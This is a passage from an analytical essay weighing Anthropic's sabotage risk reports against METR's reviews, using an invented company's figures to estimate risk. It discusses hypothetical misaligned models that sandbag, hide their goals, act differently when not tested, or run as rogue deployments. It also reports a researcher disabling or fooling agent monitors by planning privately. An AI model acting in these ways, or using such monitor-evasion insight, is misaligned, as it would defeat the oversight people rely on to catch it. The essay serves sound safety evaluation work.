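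This objection also affects the invented company's calculation. The examples treat evading the filter and passing an examination as one skill. If passing the examination is easier, some models that can't evade the filter will still conceal their goals, and the 95% detection rate assumed for models that can't evade the filter is too high.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about sandbagging. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be unreliable, because people would then use it less and give it less access. METR replied that a misaligned model might accept less use and access to mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. Anthropic had also treated being easy to jailbreak as evidence of being bad at complex tasks, but METR saw barely any connection between them.

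METR suggested that Anthropic identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence for which a different result would have changed the conclusion. Calculating a break-even value of q is one way to do this.

METR reviewed the original Opus 4.6 report and then a revised version from March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence as generally clear but says further analysis would help in some places. METR also gave weight to the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

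Like any clean record, the one from those weeks of public use is little evidence that the model isn't hiding misbehavior or waiting to misbehave. METR also couldn't have known about the January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6, because Anthropic didn't find it until August. That incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict the record of public use, but it shows that any list of incidents in March was incomplete.

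METR has been more critical of Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support that rating. METR had much more access when it reviewed the August report, including to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

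METR's review of the August misalignment section was much smaller, and Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. In a heading, thezvi sums up METR's view as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

METR tends to accept Anthropic's ratings more readily than Anthropic's arguments for them. This is reasonable because METR has its own knowledge of the models and, in several cases, confidential evidence, but a reader who has only the published report doesn't have those reasons to agree.

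Even the wording of the ratings is inconsistent. In the pilot review, METR agrees in its summary that the sabotage risk is "low", and in the main text that the risk from internal use is "very low". Nothing in the review depends on this difference, but the same difference made headlines in August.

### A human in the model's place

METR also ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) focuses on the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run inside a company but outside its control.

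The most informative result for estimating evasion comes from METR's work at Anthropic. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company acting in place of an AI model to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models.

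The exercise suggests that m1 is high and q is low in the mixture formula. Someone who can plan in private gets past the monitors, but a current model has to do much of its planning in writing, where a monitor can read it. This supports a low q better than a failed test alone, because it also explains the failure.

The argument also requires that a monitor read the model's reasoning, which depends on coverage, and that models continue to need written reasoning for complicated plans. The second condition may not last, given how quickly OpenAI's models have gained control over their written reasoning. METR's point about instinctual reasoning is consistent with its conclusion here, since defeating a monitoring system takes far more planning than keeping quiet about a goal.

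Other developers have also received outside scrutiny, but in different forms. METR lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked stealth, which is the same kind of inability claim that Anthropic makes, and its reviewers found the argument weakly supported.

### Misalignment that nobody detected

Anthropic thinks that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated. thezvi disagrees, arguing that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it and so has probably failed to mitigate it too.

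We can use the invented company's figures to check how strong this objection is. After the clean examination, there was a 1% chance that the model was misaligned and would attempt sabotage. In nearly half of that 1%, the model can evade the filter, because models that can evade it were much more likely to pass the examination. If the model is misaligned, the filter therefore has a 45% chance of missing its attempt, compared with an average of only about 7% over all models that pass.

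So the objection is correct that the usual miss rate doesn't apply. But a 55% chance of catching the attempt is still "somewhat likely", and thezvi concedes that Anthropic doesn't promise much with that wording. At least with these numbers, the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

The numbers change if the company improves its examination:

| Misaligned models exposed by the examination | Chance of undetected misalignment | Filter's miss probability if so | Annual risk of harm |
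|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of unable, 10% of able | 1.0% | 45% | 1 in 440 |
| 99% of unable, 10% of able | 0.6% | 75% | 1 in 445 |
| 95% of unable, 50% of able | 0.8% | 32% | 1 in 770 |

In the second row, the examination catches more of the clumsy models, and the chance of undetected misalignment falls by 40%. The risk hardly changes, because the filter would have stopped most of those models anyway. As a company gets better at finding models that don't hide their misalignment, thezvi's objection applies more to the models it misses. In the third row, the examination catches more of the models that do hide it, and the risk falls by over 40%.

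Another reply is that mitigations such as backups and access limits reduce the damage from an attempt whether or not a monitor flags it. For this kind of misalignment, they deserve more weight than a second monitor with the same weaknesses as the first.

### Tests as evidence, and pathways nobody listed

Another objection is that the argument is circular. thezvi points out that the evidence against covert capabilities comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation. Anthropic accepts that this could happen. Kumari reports that the company says a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces.

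In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that sandbagging was unlikely because its models had become more reliable gradually. To fake a result, a model would have had to move quickly from being really unreliable to being both able and inclined to fake it. This is a decent argument for Opus 4, but it is weaker after Mythos Preview, which was a larger jump in capability.

thezvi is also unconvinced by the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. The context that triggers bad behaviour could be the model's confidence that it isn't in a test. Such a model would count as context-dependent, a category that sounds narrow, yet it could behave badly throughout real use. In the running example it belongs with the models that pass the examination, whatever its skill at evading the filter.

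thezvi doubts that dealing with the eight listed pathways gives much evidence about an unlisted ninth. The eight would be a fair sample of the dangers only if Anthropic had prepared its safeguards without those pathways in mind. The same problem arises when a filter is measured on examples its developer anticipated. METR, however, accepted in its pilot review that low risk on each of the nine pathways then listed indicated low sabotage risk overall.

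The scope of the rating has also narrowed. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. By April, it excluded "honest mistakes" but still counted harm that was a side effect of a misaligned action. The February and August ratings therefore don't cover quite the same risks, and if anything the narrower definition makes the rise between them look smaller than it was.

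### The ratings in the mixture formula

Anthropic has published a good deal of what the formula needs, but unevenly:

| Input | What Anthropic has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt (a0 and a1) | Verbal ratings, results of alignment assessments | A number, and a separate estimate for models that can evade |
| q | "Unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, hidden-task scores | A probability, and the tests' detection rate on a model that hides its ability |
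| m0 | Catch rates for parts of the monitoring system | A miss rate for the whole chain, including human review |
| m1 | About 0% flagged for a human tester's best strategy | A miss rate for the model's own best attempts at the deployed monitors |
| c | Share of activity inspected on each surface | The chance of gaps that nobody knows about |
| Harm if an attempt succeeds | Descriptions of pathways | A probability for each pathway |

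Published risk reports mostly give numbers for safeguards, and the estimates they leave out are mostly about the model. The break-even calculations showed that the result is much more sensitive to the chance of an attempt than to the filter's ordinary miss rate.

Verbal ratings become even vaguer when a reader has to combine them. Two readers could both accept that some kind of misalignment is "very unlikely" and that its harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, assume a 50% chance that an unmitigated attempt causes the harm, and still get very different risks. If one takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.2% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, the risk is 1 in 3,300. If the other takes them to mean 5% and 55%, it is 1 in 89. The first figure is well within the invented company's limit, and the second is more than ten times that limit.

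Anthropic is concerned with outcomes that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, half or more, but it does not state the baseline likelihood. An increase of half would add 0.5 percentage points to a baseline of 1% and 5 points to a baseline of 10%, so the same rating is compatible with a tenfold difference in expected harm.

Secrecy doesn't explain most of these omissions. Anthropic redacts material that could help people misuse its models or that is commercially sensitive, but an estimated probability that a model has strong covert capabilities fits neither category. The lack of consensus it cited in 2025 doesn't explain them either, because a company can publish the range of its staff's estimates.
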